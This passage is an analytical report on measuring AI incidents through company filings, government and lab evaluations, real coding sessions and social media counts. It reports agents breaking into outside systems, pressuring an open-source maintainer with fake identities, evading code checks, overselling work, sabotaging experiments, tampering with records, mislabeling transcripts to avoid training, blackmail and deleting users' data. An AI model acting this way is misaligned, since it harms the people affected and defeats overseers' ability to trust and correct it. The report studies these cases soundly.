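In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether companies disclosed specific AI incidents in their filings. They matched 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents to 21 US-listed companies and read each company's filings for the 12 months after each incident. They graded the strongest disclosure on a four-step scale: a description of the specific incident, a related legal consequence, generic risk language, or nothing relevant. Allmendinger and colleagues cite their result as 1.3% of incidents with a specific disclosure, which would be about four of the 307. Both studies found that companies almost never tell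 investors about a particular AI incident, but they share a source of incidents and so may share its gaps.

In the larger study, the share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because incidents with a disclosed risk type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while those with an undisclosed type stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter. This may not mean that disclosure is improving, because once a company has added a general warning about inaccurate chatbots, every later incident of that type counts as disclosed.

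The sample also leaves out much of the industry. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not an SEC registrant, is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because many reports of scams and deepfakes don't identify the company behind the tool.

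### Materiality and the harms it leaves out

The law requires companies to disclose a risk in these filings if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Harm to other people meets this standard only if it is also likely to cost the company a significant amount, for example through fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

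Allmendinger and colleagues illustrate this with two Alphabet incidents from November 2024. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet's filings covered the first type of risk but not the second. A chatbot that abuses its users can drive customers away, but the public bears most of the harm from losing independent journalism, and few people could sue Google over it.

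Across the sample, companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of social system harms (four of 169 incidents), which include disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable information. Coverage of privacy and discrimination fell in between, possibly because people who suffer those harms can often complain or seek compensation. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

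A company's size also matters, because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. A $20 million settlement equals 20% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, but 0.01% for one that takes in $200 billion. This may help explain why Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only eight of its 150 incidents. The companies whose systems reach the most people can therefore have the least reason to mention any one harm.

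Materiality is the best available explanation for the gap, but the study doesn't prove it. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so some companies may have left out material risks. Fraud is a partial exception to the pattern, because companies never disclosed the risk type for 42% of the fraud incidents, even though fraud looks like an obvious business risk. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that most of the loss falls on the victims, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

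Requiring companies to report more incidents to investors would not necessarily close the gap. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the SEC define "material AI incidents", and gives examples such as major service outages and the loss of access to another company's model. Investors would learn more about companies' dependence on a few suppliers, which is one route to systemic risk. But all the examples are business problems, and a system that misled voters while working as its owner intended might not qualify. The EU's sustainability reporting uses an alternative called double materiality, which requires companies to report their effects on other people as well as the financial risks to themselves.

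The filings are least informative about the incidents most relevant to systemic risk. Companies did not disclose the risk type for 78% of incidents that harmed society as a whole, compared with 41% of those that harmed individuals or organisations.

### Silence and openness

A company that reports no incidents may still have had some, as was true of Google in the summer of 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Until then, public disclosures showed three organisations breached by Anthropic's models and none by Google's, although Google's had also breached three.

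A company may also disclose nothing because it hasn't looked. Anthropic found its own breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Outsiders sometimes notice an incident before the company does. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's. The law also often allows companies to stay silent. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of these break-outs has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident that triggers reporting in California.

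The opposite error is to treat the company that discloses most as the most dangerous. Suppose Company A has 10 breaches in a million test runs and publishes eight of them, while Company B has 40 breaches in a million runs and publishes two. Company B's breach rate is four times Company A's, but Company A appears more dangerous because it has published four times as many breaches.

Companies have reason to expect this treatment. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications led to the first action by the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In its statement, the task force referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and told all developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Hoefer adds that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone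 trying to prevent the next incident. Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 SEC filing that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could bring heavier government scrutiny, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026).

If companies respond to these penalties by searching less for incidents, each incident is less likely to be reported, and the public count falls while the harm continues. But a company that discloses more is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's incidents were real, and the Philadelphia police had good reason to criticise the delay. A company may also disclose more because it has more incidents, for instance if it gives its models more access to the internet.

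Analysts can partly check how fully a company discloses its incidents by looking at the ones outsiders discover. If journalists, victims and independent laboratories find ten incidents at a company, an analyst can count how many the company had already made public. The company is probably reporting most of what it knows if it had disclosed eight of them, but probably not if it had disclosed none. Outsiders have so far found too few incidents to score any developer this way, and they are more likely to find those that leave traces on someone else's website.

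## What academic and government evaluations add

Researchers who test a model themselves can find failures without waiting for a public incident or a disclosure by the developer. They choose the task, count the attempts and keep the transcripts, so they can calculate how often the model fails. They can also change one condition at a time to find the cause of a failure, and study harms that haven't happened yet. Incident reports offer none of this. However, a test result applies mainly to the test conditions, which may be very unlike ordinary use.

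### Capability, propensity and prevalence

Capability is whether a system can do something when testers try to get it to. Propensity is how often it does so in a given situation without being told to. Prevalence is how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures capability by asking models to break into a simulated company network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a full 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Two successes are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but they don't show whether it would attack a network unasked (propensity) or how often its customers' sessions involve break-ins (prevalence).

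### AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

In July 2026 one of AISI's capability tests accidentally produced evidence about propensity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, so the attempt was a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

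The ten runs are 8% of the total, but that average depends on how often AISI ran each model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced nine of them in 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced one in 35 (3%), and the other five models produced none in 44 combined. Counting runs gives a better rate than counting the 19 actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used access that another lab's agent had left public. Without that first agent, fewer runs might have been affected, so the 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent experiments would.

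One objection is that AISI created the conditions for this behaviour. Willison (2026) writes in *Incident Report* that the institute accidentally attacked other companies while testing models with their safety filters off. AISI hadn't specified how the agents could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. But some agents acted this way even with the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, and most runs with the same open access went as planned, so the setup doesn't fully explain what happened.

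The 21% therefore applies to Mythos 5 attempting difficult hacking tasks with open internet access, no classifiers and no rules about online conduct. Customers can't buy the model in that configuration, and few of them give an agent such a task. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The reporting probability in a test can be close to 1, but only if the testers check the transcripts. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar cases it may have missed.

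### Misbehaviour in real coding sessions

A study of real use avoids the problem of contrived tasks. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Some came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of sessions collected from open-source developers' public repositories.

Transluce looked for two behaviours, monitor evasion and overselling. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. In overselling, it leads the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. A case is severe if the behaviour is blatant or has serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. In one severe case, an agent asked its user questions, received only blank replies and then wrote up a dozen product decisions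 the user had never made.

Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against written rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged every severe verdict. The results differed greatly between the two sources:

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's own sessions, all cases | Transluce's own sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

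The rate of about 2% for each severe behaviour applies only to the SWE-chat sessions. Pooling the two sources would give about 1%, which is not the rate in either one.

Developers who leave their sessions in public repositories may not be typical either, although their sessions are probably less selected than transcripts that users post on X because something went wrong. A company with private code may review it more strictly, which could lower its rate, or give its agents riskier work, which could raise it.

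One user accounts for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half. Without this user, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions stood out because they contained explicit code review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. A developer who has no review process will have an evasion rate of zero, because there is nothing to evade. If only a quarter of the sessions included any check, the 1.9% rate across all sessions would be 7.6% among those where evasion was possible.

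The results also depend on which models people used. Claude Opus 4.6 ran nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for evasion, so the evasion rate may not hold for newer models. Comparisons between models in the data are unreliable because developers choose different models for different tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page describes the data as observational, since only one system answered each prompt and another's response is unknown.

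The severe rate could be too low, because Transluce counted a case only if the transcript alone was enough to prove it, and the judge had difficulty spotting an agent's omissions. It could also be too high, because some users may have been happy to skip a check. In one session, an agent repeatedly overrode the project's restrictions on merging code, and the user responded only by asking it to commit more changes. A severe case doesn't necessarily cause harm, since unreviewed code may work well.

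### Anthropic's search for failures

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to study by waiting for them to occur in real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a search for such failures in simulated workplaces. The researchers wrote scenarios, revised them in response to what the models did, and then ran three of the finished versions 20 times per model.

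In the first scenario, an AI laboratory was about to run an experiment that the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. Ten other models never interfered secretly, though several of them interfered without permission and told the team. In the second scenario, a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In the third, a laboratory was publishing a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to leak confidential information in three runs, six models did so once each, and six never did.

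A separate experiment shows how controlled conditions can help identify the cause of a behavior. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When told instead that transcripts labeled "compliant" would be used this way, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

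This result also gives researchers who use AI judges a reason to have people check a sample of the verdicts. It doesn't show that Transluce's judge was biased, because the instructions Transluce published mention no such consequence.

These rates are not estimates of how often models commit sabotage or fraud at work, because Lynch and colleagues were deliberately looking for failures. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it fail. The rates also depend heavily on the script. Opus 4.5 disclosed information more often in earlier versions of the leak scenario, which had a more active human go-between.

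Twenty runs also leave a wide margin of error. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 11 cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and zero cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

Lynch and colleagues present the scenarios as early warnings, not estimates of frequency. A scenario can work as a warning if something like it could plausibly arise in a real workplace. Companies already let agents edit code and company files, so the permissions in these scenarios are realistic even if the plots are dramatic.

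### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to support a conclusion, and a model can also detect a test without mentioning it.

Lynch and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an earlier scenario in which models could resort to blackmail. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, which suggests that recognising the test had made the model look safer than it was.

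Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude might have been more careful if it had believed that the systems were real. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent its own agents thought they were in a fictional scenario. Analysts therefore can't correct for test recognition by always adjusting the measured rate in the same direction. Transluce's design largely avoids the problem because its sessions came from real work.

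### From a test rate to a rate in use

The results for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how much a rate depends on the situation. The table combines AISI's result with figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which gives the counts behind OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding work.

| Situation | Behaviour counted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
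|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hardest hacking problems, without safeguards | Attacking a decoy outside the assigned task | 55.4% |
| OpenAI's workplace tasks designed to invite mistakes | Unintended outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% |
| The same kind of tasks, with rules on when to ask for approval | Unintended outcomes | 8.0% |
| AISI's hacking challenge | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% |
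| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | Serious misaligned behaviour, as flagged by OpenAI's monitoring | 0.13% |

The highest rate is about 400 times the lowest. Part of that gap is because the tests count different behaviours, but the choice of tasks also matters. OpenAI designed the hacking and workplace tests to be difficult, and the coding simulation to resemble its employees' everyday work. It treats even the simulation mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because customers use the model differently.

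The two workplace rows help to answer the objection that testers switch safeguards off, because OpenAI measured each model with and without the approval rules that users get by default. The rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than half, but reduced the newer GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An analyst therefore can't apply a standard discount to rates measured without safeguards.

Real use is a mixture of situations, so its overall rate is a weighted average:

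**prevalence = sum over all situations of (share of use × rate in that situation)**

A test measures the rate in one situation but not that situation's share of use. Suppose customers run ten million agent sessions a month, and one in 100,000 resembles AISI's test. At AISI's 21% rate for Mythos 5, we would expect unsanctioned actions in 21 of those 100 sessions. If the rate in all other sessions were one in a million, they would add another ten. Applying the 21% rate to all ten million sessions would instead give 2.1 million. The estimate depends far more on the share of use than on the margin of error in AISI's rate, and that share can be found only in the developers' records.

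Lynch and colleagues' rates have the same problem, because nobody knows how often an agent in real use encounters a founder who is hiding a payment. Transluce's sessions come from real use, so they contain a mixture of situations, but that mixture comes from one group. Applying the 1.9% to all coding sessions assumes that other developers have similar tasks, models and review rules. The near-zero rates in Transluce's own sessions show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

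### Confirming laboratory findings in the field

Simulation results are harder to dismiss as artificial if the same behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, models blackmailed people in fictional workplaces. Lynch and colleagues point to a real agent known as MJ Rathbun, which submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. In both cases an agent tried to coerce someone who stood in its way, though the methods differed.

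*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, compares theory with documented cases more systematically. It lists behaviours that would be worrying, such as deception and acquiring resources without permission, and matches them to the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's three breaches and AISI's runs. All three cases began as evaluations and, by IST's own account, involved disabled safety classifiers, so IST overstates the evidence when it argues that these behaviours have now appeared in deployment as well as in testing. The cases confirm that an agent under test can attack real systems, but the Rathbun case and Transluce's sessions are better evidence about agents in ordinary use.

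A field case can confirm that a behaviour occurs in real use, but it can't confirm the rate that a test measured. The Rathbun case would be unsurprising whether one agent in 10,000 behaved that way or one in ten million.

Incidents can also supply scenarios for new tests, so researchers can repeat something that happened only once. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built the decoy test in the table. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the decoys, although OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult tasks. But in September, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's previous models. Astra therefore looks safer than its predecessors in one test and more dangerous in the other, so a regulator who saw only one of them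 could easily rank the models wrongly for the uses that matter most.

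## Customer complaints and public posts

People who complain about an AI product or post about it online have usually run into a problem while using it for their own purposes, so their accounts cover situations that testers never thought to set up. But these people are self-selected, so analysts need to know who tends to speak up before they can draw any conclusions from the number of complaints or posts.

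### Who receives complaints

Consumers can complain to the company, to their bank or to a public authority. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, keeps complaints in its Consumer Sentinel Network database. The database also holds complaints made to state authorities, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. The FTC says only law enforcement can access it. Some product regulators collect reports directly from users. For example, the UK's medicines regulator lets patients report suspected side effects through its Yellow Card scheme. Flaw-reporting services such as FLARE-AI collect reports of faults in AI systems. These reports can describe hazards as well as incidents.

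A typical complaint names a company, describes the problem in the consumer's own words and may give the amount lost. The FTC doesn't verify complaints before storing them.

Journalists have used public records requests to obtain some of the complaints about AI that the FTC has received. Gizmodo asked for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93, at a time when the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users. Some described mental health crises, while others concerned scams or subscriptions that were hard to cancel. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two sets may overlap, so an analyst can't add them together.

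These numbers are tiny for products with so many users. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for signs of suicidal planning would have meant about a million people a week at ChatGPT's size then. That figure and the FTC's count measure different things, because ChatGPT did not necessarily cause or worsen those users' distress, and many of them live outside the United States. Still, the FTC received only 93 complaints in a year, so a large change in psychological harm could leave its count almost unchanged.

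### Which victims complain

The FTC has long known that its complaints might not be typical. It designed a survey of consumer fraud partly to find out whether the complaints in Sentinel represent people's actual experience, according to Anderson, a former FTC economist. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 to find out where victims take their complaints:

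| Who received a complaint | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | About 45% |
| The seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| A bank, card company or other payment service | About 12% |
| A Better Business Bureau (a private body that handles complaints about businesses) | Just over 2% |
| Any government body | Under 3% |
| A state or federal authority | Under 1% |

Sellers or manufacturers therefore heard from at least 30 victims for every one who went to a state or federal authority. The surveys covered ordinary consumer fraud, so these percentages may not hold for chatbots. But if AI users behave at all similarly, the companies' customer support records contain far more complaints than the FTC's database.

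The share of victims who complain also depends on the type of fraud. Around 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. At those rates, 100 complaints would imply about 500 victims of debt-relief fraud, but more than 10,000 victims of weight-loss fraud.

Victims were most likely to complain to anyone when the problem was easy to see. Among those billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained, compared with fewer than 20% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. Complaints about AI products probably follow a similar pattern. A customer charged twice by an AI company can see the error on a bank statement, while someone who receives subtly wrong medical advice may never find out. Complaints about AI are therefore likely to overrepresent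 billing problems and underrepresent the harms that matter most to a safety regulator.

Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found more complaints per head in areas that were older, richer, more urban, more educated or more heavily Black, and fewer in more heavily Hispanic areas. Anderson also found that educated victims were more likely to complain, but found no significant relationship with age. Both findings on age can be right, because complaints per head depend on the share of people who are victims as well as the share of victims who complain.

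Another study by Raval separated the two by using records of both victims and complaints from four law enforcement cases. In every case, complaints were several orders of magnitude fewer than victims, but areas with more victims produced more complaints. Complaints can therefore help an agency decide where to look, even when they are no good for estimating how many people were harmed.

An agency can also unintentionally change how many complaints it receives. Grosz and Raval (2024) compared complaints just before and just after the FTC redesigned its website to make complaining easier. The number rose by 28%, mainly because more people who started the form finished it. The extra complaints were more likely to concern telemarketing and imposter scams, in which people less often report losing money. An analyst who didn't know about the new form could have concluded that scams had become more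 common but less costly.

The same effect may soon appear in AI incident reporting. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends that New York State make AI incidents easier to report. It also notes that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe incidents on other people's computers, so complaints to the developer won't make up for missing reports. Easier reporting would give New York a better record, but the number of reports would rise in the first year even if AI systems caused no more harm than before.

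### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Social media posts are available without a records request, and many include a screenshot of what the AI system did. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, used them to look for "scheming", which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the intentions of its users or developers. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, then narrowed them down:

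| Step | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 stay in | 895 posts |
| Deduplication | Software and manual review merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

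The keyword search was deliberately broad. A post had to mention AI and contain an image or a link to a shared chat. It also needed either a word associated with misbehaviour, such as "bypass", or a sign of alarm, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji. At the screening step, the model was instructed to keep borderline posts, because the next step would remove most of them.

Scoring was stricter, as Opus 4.6 was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error if it couldn't tell an error from scheming. A score of 5 requires a screenshot or transcript of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, with ordinary explanations less plausible, though the evidence may be partial and the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter reading of the rule would have removed most of the incidents. Only one scored 8, the MJ Rathbun agent's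 attack on a matplotlib maintainer.

The case definition for these "scheming-related incidents" requires either misalignment or concealment but not harm, so not all of them are incidents in the OECD's sense. For example, OpenAI's Codex wrote a file to disk although its user had restricted it to reading, which is a hazard at most unless someone suffered a loss. Other cases were clearly harmful. Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of student submissions, and a Google coding agent erased the contents of a user's drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harms were minor or easy to repair.

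Before deduplication, 112 of the 895 posts were about the same story. Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, described how an agent built with OpenClaw, free software for creating AI agents, kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop. Deduplication software merged posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, and list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this manual review.

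The review introduced some errors. It counted five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, but the researchers' descriptions suggest there were only two Replit incidents. Two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same erased codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion also appears to be the one *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began, so posts can appear months after the events they describe. A few such errors hardly change a total of 698, but smaller groups that nobody reviewed may contain more.

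### The base-rate problem

To check the scoring, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts independently. Their weighted kappa was 0.70, good agreement for such a subjective judgement. The researchers then compared nine language models' scores with the reviewers' consensus. Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus most closely, with a kappa of 0.77, and gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task.

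However, the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for, as well as posts with no such evidence. In the screened collection, fewer than one post in 200 scored 5 or more, so 52 posts drawn at random would probably have included none that scored that high. Choosing the posts was a sensible way to test whether the model can tell strong evidence from weak, but it can't show how often the model wrongly accepts an irrelevant post when nearly all the posts are irrelevant.

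This is known as the base-rate problem. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to just 0.2% of the 183,420 screened posts, about 367 of the 895 posts with such scores, or 41%, would be false hits. Deduplication would remove few of them, because most would be about unrelated things, so they could make up more than half of the final 698.

The 0.2% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. 52 posts are far too few to rule it out. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

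False hits would affect the trend differently from the total. The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same time the number of screened posts grew by a factor of only 1.7. This is what a constant error rate of 0.2% would imply if deduplication removed none of the false hits:

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
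| Screened posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 183,420 |
| Incidents found | 65 | 319 | 698 |
| False hits at 0.2% | 62 | 107 | 367 |
| Incidents left | 3 | 212 | 331 |

If the error rate is constant, false hits can grow only as fast as the number of posts screened, so they can't explain a 4.9-fold increase. Removing them would make the growth steeper. The total of 698 is therefore much less certain than the finding that something increased.

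Scoring errors could still explain some of the trend, because the error rate may have changed. As more people used agents for long tasks, more of their screenshots may have shown complicated behaviour that a model could misclassify as disobedience. A rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.6% would produce the whole increase without any genuine cases. That seems unlikely, given the documented cases from the final month, but the published validation can't rule out a smaller rise that explains part of the increase.

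A better check would take little work. People could score a random sample of the 895 accepted posts, with separate samples for the first and last months. If they judged 150 out of 200 to be genuine cases, then about 75% of the accepted posts would be genuine, give or take six percentage points. A similar sample of rejected posts would show roughly how many genuine cases the model had missed, though it would have to be much larger because those cases are rare.

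### Why the monthly count rose

If most of the increase is genuine, it could still have several causes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' main argument against greater public attention as the explanation is that incidents grew much faster than general discussion. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased by a factor of only 1.3. Incidents also kept rising when a statistical model adjusted for the daily volume of both kinds of post.

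Those tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the rise and rule out the idea that people simply talked more about AI. They don't measure how willing users were to post a screenshot when an agent misbehaved, which could have changed much faster than discussion overall. The researchers accept that better reporting of strong evidence might account for part of the rise.

The computer scientist Cal Newport blames OpenClaw. According to Summify's *Can AI “Scheme”?*, a machine-written summary of his video, he argues that the figures mostly show people tweeting about home-made agents with few safeguards. He also connects a spike in late February to Yue's post. Reposts of her story can't explain that spike in the published total, because all 112 posts count as one incident. But her post may have encouraged other users to share failures they would otherwise not have posted. Deduplication would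 correctly keep those cases, since they are separate events.

OpenClaw could also have increased exposure, because it let ordinary users easily give an agent access to their computers and email. Newport dates the launch to 25 January 2026, while the study dates it to November 2025. The timing fits his argument better if his date is right. Recalculating the growth without the OpenClaw cases would show how much of it depends on that one product.

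OpenClaw was one of several changes during the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list new models released in that period by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, many of them designed to act with less supervision. They conclude that their data can't separate the effects of more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave. Newport's explanation is therefore consistent with their count and contradicts only the stronger claim, which many readers took from the headlines, that AI systems had become five times more likely to scheme.

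Some of the screenshots may be fake. Anyone can edit an image of a conversation, and a shocking one attracts attention. A link to a shared chat is much harder to forge, but such links rarely capture what a coding agent does on someone's computer. The study used Opus 4.6 to reject jokes, promotions and implausible evidence. This probably removes crude fakes, but a well-made one looks just like a real screenshot. The researchers compare their data with Yellow Card reports, which are useful in aggregate although nobody can vouch for every one of them. That comparison works better for spotting a new problem than for measuring a trend, because the share of fakes may grow as the subject becomes popular.

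Faked images could explain the increase only if they multiplied faster than genuine cases. An analyst could test this by calculating the trend from shared links alone, or by asking a random sample of posters for their original logs.

### Scheming or ordinary error

Critics also dispute the word "scheming". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and attributed human traits to animals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite this criticism as a reason to look beyond contrived experiments. Posts on X avoid contrived settings, but each is an anecdote, so the study addresses only part of the criticism.

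Bordoloi, a journalist, argues that an agent may delete files because it misunderstood an instruction or lost track of earlier ones. The researchers largely agree, writing that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing other goals is "inherently blurred" and that the more severe harms in their data are hard to attribute to strategic scheming. The distinction makes no difference to someone who has lost years of photographs, but it matters for predicting future incidents, because better models should misunderstand fewer instructions and might become better at concealment.

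Bordoloi also suggests that the matplotlib agent's owner may have ordered the attack. The owner later published the agent's standing instructions, which didn't explicitly call for an attack. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because outsiders have only the owner's word that the instructions were complete.

He also uses the wrong denominator when he infers that AI systems behave well more than 99% of the time. He divides the 698 incidents by the 183,420 screened posts, which gives about 0.4%. But a language model had selected those posts as possible evidence of misbehaviour, so they are not a sample of ordinary AI use. Opus 4.6 then rejected most of them because the evidence was weak or irrelevant. The 0.4% therefore reflects how selective the scoring was and can't be used to estimate how often AI systems misbehave.

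### The figures for July 2026

CLTR has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June. News outlets around the world covered the increase, including The News International in *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

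The choice of baseline exaggerates this increase. The original study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. If the Observatory still counts in the same way, incidents in July only returned to their early spring level after a quiet June, and it is hard to justify calling the month a record. If it has changed its method since March, the two periods are not comparable.

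The Observatory warns that its figures are affected by the spread of AI tools, how active users are and how willing they are to report, according to *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026). Also in July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked outside companies. That news could have made users more likely to notice misbehaviour and post about it.

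Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases, and that the Observatory believes it is undercounting. Both are plausible. Developers give agents access to files and databases, know what the agents were supposed to do, and often use X. Company confidentiality rules may stop staff from posting, and a patient or a schoolteacher may not realise that anything went wrong. The Observatory's count is therefore mostly evidence about coding agents.

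OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single incident entry that the monitor's software created from a news story about July's 300-odd cases. Someone who cites both this entry and the original count as separate evidence would be using the same posts twice.

### A random sample of Grok's images

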